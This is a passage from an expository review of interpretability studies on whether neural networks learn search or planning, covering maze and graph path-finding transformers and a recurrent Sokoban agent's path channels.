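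However, competing influences on the target don't rule out search. A planner could weigh a nearby piece of cheese against a distant corner, then find a route to whichever scored higher. The agent must have some way of finding routes, because the correct turn toward a distant square depends on walls far from the fork. Mini and colleagues didn't examine how it does this. The network may use one general route-finding process for both targets or separate rules for each.

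A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, gives some support to the idea of reweighting. It found no channels specialized for particular targets. Adding the same number at every position in a channel was enough to redirect the agent completely. A uniform addition can't specify a new location, so it must have changed how strongly the agent responded to the existing targets.

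A better test for search would aim the edit at a maze square just behind a wall, so that the only route there starts in the opposite direction. If the agent reliably took the long way around, the edit would have to be affecting a process that finds routes. If it walked into the nearest dead end, a rule such as "move toward the strongest signal" would explain its behavior better. Average scores over all the squares in a maze don't separate these two cases. Researchers have made more detailed edits in a network that plays Sokoban, where they can change individual steps of a plan.

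### What each test can establish

When a network passes one of these tests, the result usually rules out one explanation and leaves others open. A failure can be harder to interpret, because it may have causes unrelated to the method the network uses.

| Change | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| New map | The network isn't repeating memorized routes, but may use a heuristic that works on both maps | The method may depend on the old map, or the network may not have learned the new one well enough |
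| Longer path | The method works beyond the training range, though it may be a simple rule | The network may have no general method, or may search but not far enough |
| Loops or a different kind of start | The method doesn't depend on the feature that changed | The errors may match those of a particular heuristic |
| Goal moved in the input | The goal's position affects the route | The network may prefer another target or be unable to find the route |
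| Goal edited inside the network | The edited activations help determine the target | The edit may have been too weak, or other parts of the network may also record the goal |

Some alternative explanations for a network's failure are easy to check. Tong and colleagues confirmed that their network always made valid moves before they taught it any shortest paths, so it's unlikely that it failed on long ones because it didn't know the map. If a recurrent network fails, a researcher can run it for more rounds. If it then succeeds, its method was sound but hadn't finished.

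Predicting the errors a particular heuristic would make also helps, because errors such as leftover loops can identify it. A network that succeeds from a start that isn't a dead end can't be relying on a rule that requires one, but it may still be relying on a rule that fails only when there are two routes to the goal.

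## Reading the path-finding algorithm out of a transformer

Tests on new mazes can rule out particular heuristics, but researchers have to examine a successful network's computation to identify the method it uses. They have done this in detail for three small transformers that read a graph as a list of edges, and found a different algorithm in each.

### From a guess to an intervention

Researchers usually guess an algorithm, work out what a network running it would have to store at each layer, look for that information, and then change it to see whether the output changes as predicted.

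Suppose a network has to go from B to G in the eight-cell maze with the connection between G and H closed. It might start at the goal and move back one cell per layer. If so, the position where the network produces its answer should hold F, then E, then A in successive layers, which researchers can test with probes. If the probes find E at the expected layer, the researchers can replace it with D, copied from a run with H as the goal. The next layer should then retrieve C instead of A, and the network should step to C.

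The intervention matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Probes can also score fairly well without finding anything. For example, in a six-by-six maze with no loops and all cells connected, wall probes that always predict a wall at the outer edge and an opening everywhere else are right about 65% of the time.

A failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. The probe detects only what it can compute as a weighted sum of activations, so its success can depend on how researchers define the labels it is trained to predict. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work on a board game in which whether linear probes could recover the board state depended on how the researchers had labeled it.

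### A map of the maze

Ivanitskiy and colleagues ran into both problems with their maze transformers. Linear probes could read the maze from the second layer of their best network, but some of the network's routes still went through walls. On new six-by-six mazes without loops, 99.2% of its routes reached the goal, but only 84.0% avoided crossing a wall. On seven-by-seven mazes, larger than the densely connected ones in its training data, the figures were 98.4% and 29.7%. The stored map may have been wrong where the routes crossed walls. Comparing each illegal step with the probes' predictions there would settle this.

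Their negative results were ambiguous too. Some of their other networks solved mazes well even though linear probes couldn't recover the maze from them. Those networks either worked without a map or stored one in a form the probes couldn't detect. In the best network, the map improved during the same periods of training as its maze-solving did, which the researchers call "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the network uses the map.

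Several of the same researchers later used sparse autoencoders, which don't require choosing a form in advance, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of features from a large set, only a few of which are active at once. To find which features stood for connections in the maze, the researchers trained decision trees to predict each connection from the features.

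Two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. In the input, a semicolon follows each connection. Attention heads in the first layer copy the two connected cells to the semicolon's position, which then holds a record of the connection. Terry represents each connection with one feature, while Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

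Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed. Editing with a probe changes the activations along a single direction, and in a network like Stan that change would also disturb the general feature.

They then switched the features for single maze connections on or off inside the networks and checked whether the routes changed to match. In the eight-cell maze, for example, going from E to H takes five steps while the connection between G and H is closed. Switching on the feature for that connection should make the network take the three-step route through F and G. The edits worked often enough to show that the networks use these records, although in Stan adding a connection worked in only 35% of cases.

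Spies and colleagues found that features were easier to switch on than off, and suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Stan failed every test of switching off, but only because the input for that test has to include the extra connection, and Stan can't handle inputs longer than those in training. So only Terry's results can support the suggestion, and those tests used a stronger edit to switch features on than to switch them off. The researchers switched a feature on at every semicolon, usually at the highest value they had observed. A real connection appears at only one semicolon, so switching its feature off removed one signal of ordinary strength.

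A stored map contains the legal steps but not which of them lead to the goal, so the network still needs a process to find the route. The edits show that this process depends on the map, but not what the process is, because a network that traced the path back from the goal would respond to a new connection in much the same way as one that compared routes. Sorting the edits by their distance from the current cell would help. If a distant new connection changes the next step, the network can't be choosing steps from its immediate surroundings alone.

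### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues worked out much more of the route-finding process, on a simpler kind of graph. They trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children. The network reads the edges, the goal and the root, then writes the path from the root to the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

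The network works backward from the goal, which is easier because a node can have two children but only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical paper about the same kind of task, notes that finding the path from the root requires first finding the path from the goal and then reversing it.

The eight-cell maze can illustrate the method if B is the root, G is the goal and every connection points away from B. In the table, "final position" means the position of the last node written so far, where the network produces the next node.

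| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes held at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, and the goal to the final position | G |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at G and fetches its first node | F, G |
| 3 | Does the same for F | E, F, G |
| 4 | Does the same for E | A, E, F, G |
| 5 | Does the same for A | B, A, E, F, G |
| 6 | Has nothing left to climb | B, A, E, F, G |

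The node after B is A, so the network writes A.

Probe results support the first row. A probe reading the position of an edge's second node identified the whole edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00, a perfect score, after it. The score for identifying the goal from the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The goal result agrees with the earlier patching experiment, from which Sheshadri and colleagues inferred that an attention head copies the goal to other positions early on.

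For the climb itself, the researchers used *causal scrubbing*. Activation patching usually swaps in something different and checks whether the answer changes. Causal scrubbing swaps in something that ought to be equivalent and checks whether the answer stays the same. If the head in layer 3 does nothing but supply the node two steps above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work just as well. The measure is the share of the network's performance that survives the swap,

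(*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random)

where *L* is the loss, or average error, after the swap, for random guessing and for the unaltered network. If guessing had a loss of 3.0, the network 0.1 and the altered network 0.39, the share would be 90%. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it was close to 100% for paths of up to five steps, the farthest that five climbing layers can reach. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it tests whether the head's output matters in the way the guess says and in no other way.

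On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but the last two did not. The network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions that have no other use, such as commas. The researchers call these positions register tokens. Suppose the path runs through nodes 0, 1, 2 and so on to a goal at 6. After four layers, the final position holds 6, 5, 4 and 3. If one of the register tokens started from 3, it now holds 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both stretches contain 3, so a later layer can join them into the whole path.

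A probe could read the predicted stretches from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the contents of these tokens with those from other trees had no effect for goals up to four steps away and very little at five steps, but it had a significant effect on longer paths. We would expect this if the network needs the extra stretches only when the goal is out of reach.

The register tokens can't take the goal into account because they come before it in the input, and each position receives information only from earlier ones. Most of them start from the same node name across different trees. The one at position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6 unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Brinkmann and colleagues call these starting nodes subgoals, but the network selects them without regard to the goal, so the stretches of path it prepares from them may not be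 needed.

When this isn't enough, the network falls back on a heuristic that favors children of the current node that aren't leaves. For each edge, the last two heads lower the score of the node it leads to and raise the score of the node it comes from, ignoring edges that leave the current node. For most nodes inside the tree, the two changes roughly cancel out. The scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree only fall, and the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own only rise. The heuristic works best on long paths, because in a tree of 16 nodes these have fewer forks.

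Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed one network, and only on inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward, although they trained it on every order. They found preliminary signs that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

### Merging lists of reachable nodes

The six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs uses a version of the faster doubling method, in which each layer merges lists of nodes. Each node's list may contain either the nodes it can reach or the nodes that can reach it. The example below uses the second kind of list for the same eight-cell tree, with every merge as large as possible.

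| Node | From the edges alone | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | B |
| E | A | A, B | A, B |
| F | E | E, A | E, A, B |
| G | F | F, E | F, E, A, B |
| C | B | B | B |
| D | C | C, B | C, B |
| H | D | D, C | D, C, B |

After two merges, G's list contains A but not C, so the first step from B must be to A. Climbing from G to B one node at a time takes four layers.

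Saparov and colleagues wanted to find the algorithm without having to guess it first. Their procedure reconstructs the transformer's computation on one input at a time.

1. Run the network and record its activations, attention weights and answer.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight that feeds the answer to zero, and then to a high value. If either change lowers the score of the answer enough, mark that transfer of information as important.
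3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and mark every transfer that affects either the answer or an important transfer in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important transfer depends on, by replacing one node name in the input with an unused one, or erasing the marker for one position, and checking whether the two positions still match each other as before.
5. Starting from the first layer, keep only transfers whose required information could have arrived through earlier ones and that contribute to the answer.

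Researchers had to raise attention weights as well as remove them because a position sometimes attended strongly to every other position except one, and that exception carried the information. Looking only for high attention would have missed it.

The resulting diagram shows which positions passed information to which others, and what they passed. Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken chain of merges carried that node from its place in the input to the final position. They report that path merging explains almost all of the 2,000 new inputs they tested. The procedure didn't find path merging in an untrained network. That check was important because the procedure has three adjustable thresholds and might have found merges in any network.

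Still, an input counts as explained if merging was enough to carry the path to the answer. Other processes may also have contributed, since the analysis discards any transfer that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. Causal scrubbing could test the merging explanation more strictly. If a node's position holds only that node's list, replacing the position's contents with an equivalent list from another graph shouldn't change the answer.

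The diagrams also show that many merges didn't combine the largest lists available at their layer. Six layers are more than the network needs for the longest searches that fit in its input, so training did not require every merge to be as large as possible. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on look-aheads up to 12 did not keep working at much longer distances.

The procedure takes a lot of compute because the number of forward passes grows with the square of the input's length, so Saparov and colleagues could apply it only to their smaller networks.

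### Distances between edges

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs that have up to ten nodes and can contain loops. Accuracy was 99.42% on test graphs that did not appear in training. If the first layer only collected the edges, the network would have one layer left for following the path, which can have up to nine steps. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of a step-by-step method and propose that the network measures distances instead.

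Their explanation uses the *line graph*, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. The structure of any graph can be written as a matrix called the Laplacian,

*L* = *D* − *A*

where *A* records which nodes are joined and *D* records how many neighbors each node has. (Cohen and colleagues use a version that adjusts for differences in the number of neighbors.) The eigenvectors of this matrix assign numbers to the nodes. Those with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues change as little as possible between neighbors, so they can serve as coordinates that place closely connected nodes near each other. Mathematicians call the full set of eigenvalues the graph's spectrum. Applied to the line graph, the method gives coordinates to the edges of the original graph.

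With the connection between G and H open, the eight-cell maze is a ring, and so is its line graph. The first two coordinates place the eight edges evenly around a circle. Suppose the network is at B and has to reach H. The table gives the straight-line distance between each edge at B and each edge at H, for a circle of radius 1.

| Edge at B | Edge at H | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| B–C | D–H | 1.41 |
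| B–C | G–H | 1.85 |
| A–B | D–H | 1.85 |
| A–B | G–H | 2.00 |

The closest pair includes the edge from B to C, so the next node is C. Repeating the comparison from C gives D and then H. The method therefore finds the three-step route in the ring, whereas dead-end filling keeps both routes.

After the first layer, the distances between the network's representations of edges had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the spectral coordinates. In the second layer, one kind of attention head attends to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the goal, the two sets that the method compares. During training, the network first learned paths of a single edge and then improved on all longer paths at the same time. This is more consistent with measuring distance than with searching outward one step at a time.

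Cohen and colleagues also wrote the method as an ordinary program, Spectral Line Navigation, which solved 99.32% of the test problems. This shows that the method works, but not that the network uses it, because any good path-finding algorithm would score about the same. The network tends to fail when many routes are only slightly longer than the shortest one, so checking whether the program fails on the same graphs would be more informative. One coordinate per edge was enough for about 80% of the graphs, but the program apparently had the advantage of using as many as it needed for the rest.

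One prediction based on the explanation did prove correct. Cohen and colleagues reasoned that representing the Laplacian fully takes at least as many numbers per position as the graph has edges, which can be 45 with ten nodes. A network of width 64 learned the task, and one of width 32 failed. The narrower network succeeded when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges but failed when the limit was 35. However, other methods that keep track of every edge might need the same width, and it isn't obvious why a method that can usually work with one coordinate per edge would need 45.

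The main weakness is that nobody has intervened on the distances. The correlation is also an average over 100 versions of each graph with the edges reordered and the nodes renamed, so the distances in a single run may match less well. Neither the correlation nor the attention patterns show how a single layer could calculate such coordinates. This algorithm has the least support of the three as an account of what the network computes.

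### Why similar tasks gave different algorithms

The three networks differ in several respects that could affect which algorithm they learn.

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Binary trees, 16 nodes | One-way edges without cycles, up to 41 nodes | Two-way edges, loops allowed, up to 10 nodes |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| What each position sees | Earlier positions | All positions | Earlier positions |
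| Required answer | Whole path to a leaf | Next node on any path | Whole shortest path |
| Algorithm | Climbing from the goal | Merging lists | Comparing distances between edges |
| Main evidence | Causal scrubbing | Perturbed attention | Correlation |

The type of graph explains part of the difference. In a tree, each node has one parent, so a network can climb by storing a single node. When nodes have several parents, a network that works backward has to keep track of all of them, which makes a list useful. In a graph with two-way edges, nodes have no parents to follow.

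But the type of graph can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues point to a study by Khona and co-authors, who trained transformers to find paths in graphs with one-way edges and no cycles, the kind Saparov and colleagues used. Those networks chose steps by the distance between learned representations of nodes, a method much closer to the spectral one than to path merging.

Depth probably matters too. Two layers are too few for climbing, while six are enough for either climbing or merging. The methods of the two six-layer networks are also more alike than their names suggest, because the tree network's register tokens prepare stretches of path in parallel and its last layers join them. It does this only for long paths, and it has to prepare the stretches before it processes the goal. Every position in the other network can attend to the whole input, so that network can update the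 lists for all nodes throughout.

*Emergent human-like path preferences and implicit subgoal selection in transformers* (Li and McClelland, 2024) provides the best evidence on how the presentation of the graph affects what a network learns. Li and McClelland trained two-layer networks on shortest paths in eight-node graphs. When the input named the graph with a single token, the network had to store the graph in its weights. These networks solved about 86% of new start-goal pairs in familiar graphs, but couldn't be tested on unfamiliar ones. When the input listed the edges instead, the networks also solved about 80% of problems in new graphs if they wrote the path one node at a time, and extra layers helped them a lot. Training on the same task therefore favors either storing graphs in the weights or learning a method for reading them, depending on the input.

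Li and McClelland also probed networks that filled in all the intermediate nodes at once. After the first layer, the probes could already predict some nodes on the path, most reliably those in the middle and those that lie on many shortest paths. The researchers interpret this as an implicit choice of subgoals, similar to the ones people choose, but the network might instead fill in the easiest nodes first. To show that these nodes are subgoals, an experiment would have to change one of them and find that the rest of the path changes to pass through the new node.

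Chance may also affect which algorithm a network learns. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to a network's settings or starting weights led it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm. The three experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference was decisive. Training one design on all three kinds of graph, several times each, would separate the effect of the graph from the effects of depth and chance.

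### Which algorithms compare alternatives

The transformer doesn't compare routes when it climbs from the goal, because each node in a tree has at most one parent. There is good causal evidence that it looks ahead along this single path. Only the fallback heuristic compares child nodes, and it checks whether they are leaves, not whether they lead to the goal.

Path merging covers every branch, including those that don't lead to the goal. If each node's list contains the nodes reachable from it, the network can compare the start's neighbors by checking which of them has the goal on its list. But the lists don't record distance, so if both neighbors lead to the goal, the network can't use the lists to pick the shorter route. Training didn't require the shorter route, since any path to the goal counted as correct.

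The spectral method ranks the possible next steps. It resembles stepping to whichever neighbor is nearer the goal, but with a much better measure of distance than one that ignores walls. If the network uses this method, it is searching in the basic sense, though unlike A\* the method doesn't keep unfinished routes to return to later.

None of the researchers altered the network's internal representations to make the preferred branch look worse, which would directly test whether the network compares branches. In the ring, this would mean moving the representation of the edge between B and C away from those of the edges at H. If the network then stepped to A, its first choice would depend on how the two branches compared. If it still stepped to C, either the distances don't decide the move or the network also stores them elsewhere.

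## Tracing a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Someone who takes a wrong turn in a maze can walk back, but a wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, sometimes long before the player runs into the problem. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large level.

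The network that researchers have studied most closely on Sokoban learned from rewards alone, whereas the path-finding transformers trained on correct answers. In one version, it gets 10 points for solving a level, gains 1 point when a box moves onto a target, loses 1 point when a box moves off one, and loses 0.1 points for every move. Its training included no example solutions and no search algorithm, so any search it does developed during training.

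### Three layers, run three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the network at DeepMind and described it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that the programmers gave it no separate simulation of the game for trying out moves. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. It carries its internal state over to the next move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. This layout later made the network much easier to interpret than a transformer.

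The levels are 10-by-10 grids with walls around the edge and four boxes. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with the structure of a planning algorithm built in solved between 56% and 84%. The first network's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, though it had never trained on more than four.

Guez and colleagues also gave the trained network extra computation time by showing it the opening position for up to ten additional steps, during which its moves had no effect. This raised the success rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times in a row. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR AI trained their own copy of the network and found that six extra steps raised the share of medium levels it solved by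 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to 81.3%.

Recurrent maze networks also do better when they run longer, and at least one of them fills in dead ends without comparing routes. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behavior, so their results don't show what method the network uses. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR AI's post about its copy of the network, asked whether the network might be using the extra time to compute more complex features of the current position, as a deeper network would, instead of searching.

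### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square. The first was whether a box would leave the square and, if so, in which direction the next push would send it. The second was whether the agent would step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, and also giving them the numbers for neighboring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen.

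The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected lines from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these lines grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes change course. In one level, the first line took a box through a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way around. A few rounds of computation later, the network had switched to a longer route that worked. The researchers selected these examples from levels they built by hand, but the average results agree with them. Over 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

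To test whether the agent follows this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations at each square of the short route, and an arrow pointing into the long route at that route's first square. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Box's route |
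|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits of the same size in random directions worked between 4% and 34% of the time. The arrow covered only the beginning of the long route, so the network must have computed the rest itself. The cheese experiments lack this kind of evidence, because an edit there might only have strengthened a pull toward one part of the maze. But the researchers discouraged one route and encouraged the other at the same time, so the result doesn't show that making the preferred route look worse would have been enough on its own.

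### Fifty moves ahead, and walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on much harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan was harder. When they edited the direction stored for one box, the agent pushed it the new way 49.3% of the time. Many of the failed edits would have left the box stuck against a wall. Counting an edit as successful if any of the three other directions works raises the figure to 82.5%. By the same measure, edits to the agent's own movements succeeded only 20.7% of the time, far below the results from the handmade levels. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes and repeated the edits at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square, which left the rest of the plan contradicting the edit.

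The FAR AI team also noticed the agent walking in circles. It would return to where it had been without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step for no visible gain. They collected 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps. According to the team, the agent paces because training rewards it for completing its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

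Several results support this:

- When a cycle began, the plan was worse than at the same point in other games (an F1 score of 51% against 68%), and during cycles it improved about 60% faster per step.
- Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle later in a level with an equal number of thinking steps, 82% of those cycles disappeared.
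- They retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The total time it spent in cycles hardly changed, but it spent more of that time standing still.

The third result is the most convincing, because an agent that was merely lost would have no reason to replace walking with waiting. But some cycles are probably accidental, since a quarter of the early ones remained even with thinking time.

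The extra time mostly prevents greedy mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have those steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* notes that some greed may be sensible, because a network that loses points for every step can score higher by solving slightly fewer levels more quickly.

These results didn't show how the network arrives at its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, because finding one would have suggested that the network compares plans, but they didn't find one. The benefit of thinking time also didn't track the number of positions that A\* had to examine on the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the best.

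### Channels that store directions

Some of the same researchers revised that account a year later in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 channels of the FAR AI network by hand and found that they could read the plan without probes. They call 59 of the channels path channels. Twenty of these each stand for pushing a box in one direction, ten each stand for the agent moving in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it down.

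Suppose a box is on square 1 of this small board and the target is square 9. The agent has enough open floor around the board to get behind the box.

```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

Two routes have only one bend each.

| Route | Active in "box down" | Active in "box right" |
|---|---|---|
| Down, then right | 1, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Right, then down | 3, 6 | 1, 2 |

The channels can hold both routes at the same time. They conflict only at square 1, where the box can't go both ways.

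Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes its value to the short-term channel.

### Building a path and choosing between paths

The network builds these paths with the small filters, or kernels, in its convolutional layers. The main steps are easy to follow on the small board, but the real network spreads them over many channels and separates them less cleanly.

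1. *Starting.* Kernels that detect boxes and targets switch on the first few squares. "Down" and "right" become active at square 1, where the box is. "Right" becomes active at 8 and "down" at 6, because those pushes would put a box on the target.
2. *Extending.* One kernel copies a "down" value to the square below, which extends a path forward from a box. Another copies it to the square above, which extends a path backward from a target. After one round of this, "down" is also active at 4 and 3, and "right" at 2 and 7, so both routes are complete. Separate kernels make turns by copying a value from one direction's channel into another's. They are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.
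3. *Stopping.* Negative contributions at walls, boxes and targets keep paths from running on past them.
4. *Pruning.* Put a wall on square 8. The wall produces a negative value there in the "right" channel, and the kernels that extend paths backward now carry this negative value back through 7 and 4 to square 1. "Down" becomes weaker at the box, which leaves the other route.
5. *Choosing.* At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. A small advantage grows until only one direction remains.
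6. *Moving.* Other kernels turn the box's path into a path for the agent, which has to stand on the opposite side of the box from the direction of the push. A last group of channels picks out the next move.

The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because paths grow a square at a time and the shorter one connects first, much as in breadth-first search. It has no separate record of how long a path is. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by starting the network with two half-built paths in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network took the longer path. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter.

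### Evidence for the mechanism

The researchers first tested whether the path channels hold the plan. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current position. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To check whether this difference came only from erasing more channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

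They then edited the channels to change the agent's next move, and counted an edit as successful if any alternative move worked.

| Edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next move | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movements | 82.5% |
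| Earlier probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

We learn little about planning from the two highest scores, because those channels only carry the chosen move to the output. The box path channels matter more. Reading them directly is simpler than using the earlier probe, but it improves control by less than four points.

Evidence for pruning comes from a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread from the wall back to the junction, and a path along the other branch reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the first path and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening 85.1% of the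 time in long-term channels but 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers suggest that short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions.

To study the competition itself, they used a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route faded within two steps, but when they set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both stayed active. The result is clean, but it comes from a single constructed level.

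Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed much the same structure. An automatic labeling method found between 28 and 38 path and next-move channels in each of the five networks. All five had the forward and backward kernels, and most clearly showed the pattern of mutual suppression. The replication compared channels and weights but didn't repeat the interventions, so it shows that training reliably produces these parts, but not that every network depends on them equally. In the original network, the suppression pattern appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues likewise found that in their network, the plan and the benefit from thinking time emerged together within the first 50 million steps.

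### Making the paths reach farther

If this account is right, it should explain some of the network's failures. The original network can't produce moves on boards larger than 10 by 10, because its final layers accept only a fixed number of squares. The 2024 team replaced those layers with a small probe that reads out the next move on a board of any size. The network then solved winding corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on all larger ones, however long it ran.

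The path channels showed why. Their values faded as a path grew, and on a 40-by-40 board the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's state by 1.2, without any retraining. It could then solve the winding levels up to 25 by 25, and it solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the misleading junction. (The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix 1.2 was the factor that worked. At 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 board went around in a loop and the network couldn't back out of it.)

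This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used their explanation to repair a failure. When a network fails on longer paths, it is usually unclear whether its method has stopped working. For this network, the repair showed that the method still worked at the greater distance, but the signal was too weak to travel that far.

### Is it search?

Judged by the five claims, the network does much more than dead-end filling. It solves new levels, so it isn't repeating memorized answers. It relies on some heuristics, such as preferring straight lines. Edits to its plan show that it looks ahead.

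The network also compares alternatives, at least for the path of a single box. Two routes can be active together until an obstacle far along one of them weakens its signal at the box, and the other route takes over. The experiment at the wall comes close to testing this directly, because it changed the network's internal signal for how good one branch was. The comparison is crude, however, because it depends on the relative strength of two signals at a square. That strength reflects which path connected first and fixed biases between directions, as well as whether the path works.

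The network doesn't satisfy the last claim, which requires it to accept new kinds of goal. The rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right exists only in the weights of the "right" kernels. If boxes slid until they hit something, those kernels would build the wrong paths, whereas A\* would need only a new list of legal moves. The goal is also built in, because paths start from what the network's first layers recognize as a box or a target. The network can handle targets in new places, but it can't accept an instruction such as "keep this box off that square".

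Researchers can change the network's plan more easily than its goal. In the 2024 experiments, when the team stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. To apply Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search, researchers would have to edit whatever marks a square as a target. Eight of the channels respond mainly to targets, boxes or the agent, so they would be the ones to try editing.

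Taufeeque and colleagues say this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, and that their results settle whether such mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that the path channels work like an internal estimate of value, which differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. The case for calling this network a mesa-optimizer is much stronger than it was for the maze network that fills dead ends. Whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on whether "this path connects a box to a target" counts as an objective represented inside it. If so, the network searches for paths that satisfy that objective, but nobody has found a part that scores a complete plan for all four boxes.

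The network uses its extra time to extend and prune paths, and it does so with ordinary convolutions. This partly answers the question of whether it uses that time for search or for more feature extraction, since both descriptions are accurate.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they list two kinds of behavior that their account doesn't cover. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and returns to the first, which saves walking, and they don't know how the network times these switches. Its choice of plan can also change when an obstacle has a slightly different shape or the agent starts one square over, even when the change doesn't affect which plan is best.

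The first gap matters more. Finding a path for one box is close to solving a maze, but Sokoban is harder largely because boxes get in each other's way, so the order of the pushes can determine whether a level is solvable. The long-term channels explain how the network stores the fact that two boxes will cross the same square at different times, but not how it determines which should go first. The network doesn't choose the order reliably, since it solves only 42.8% of the hard levels, or 49.7% with six thinking steps.

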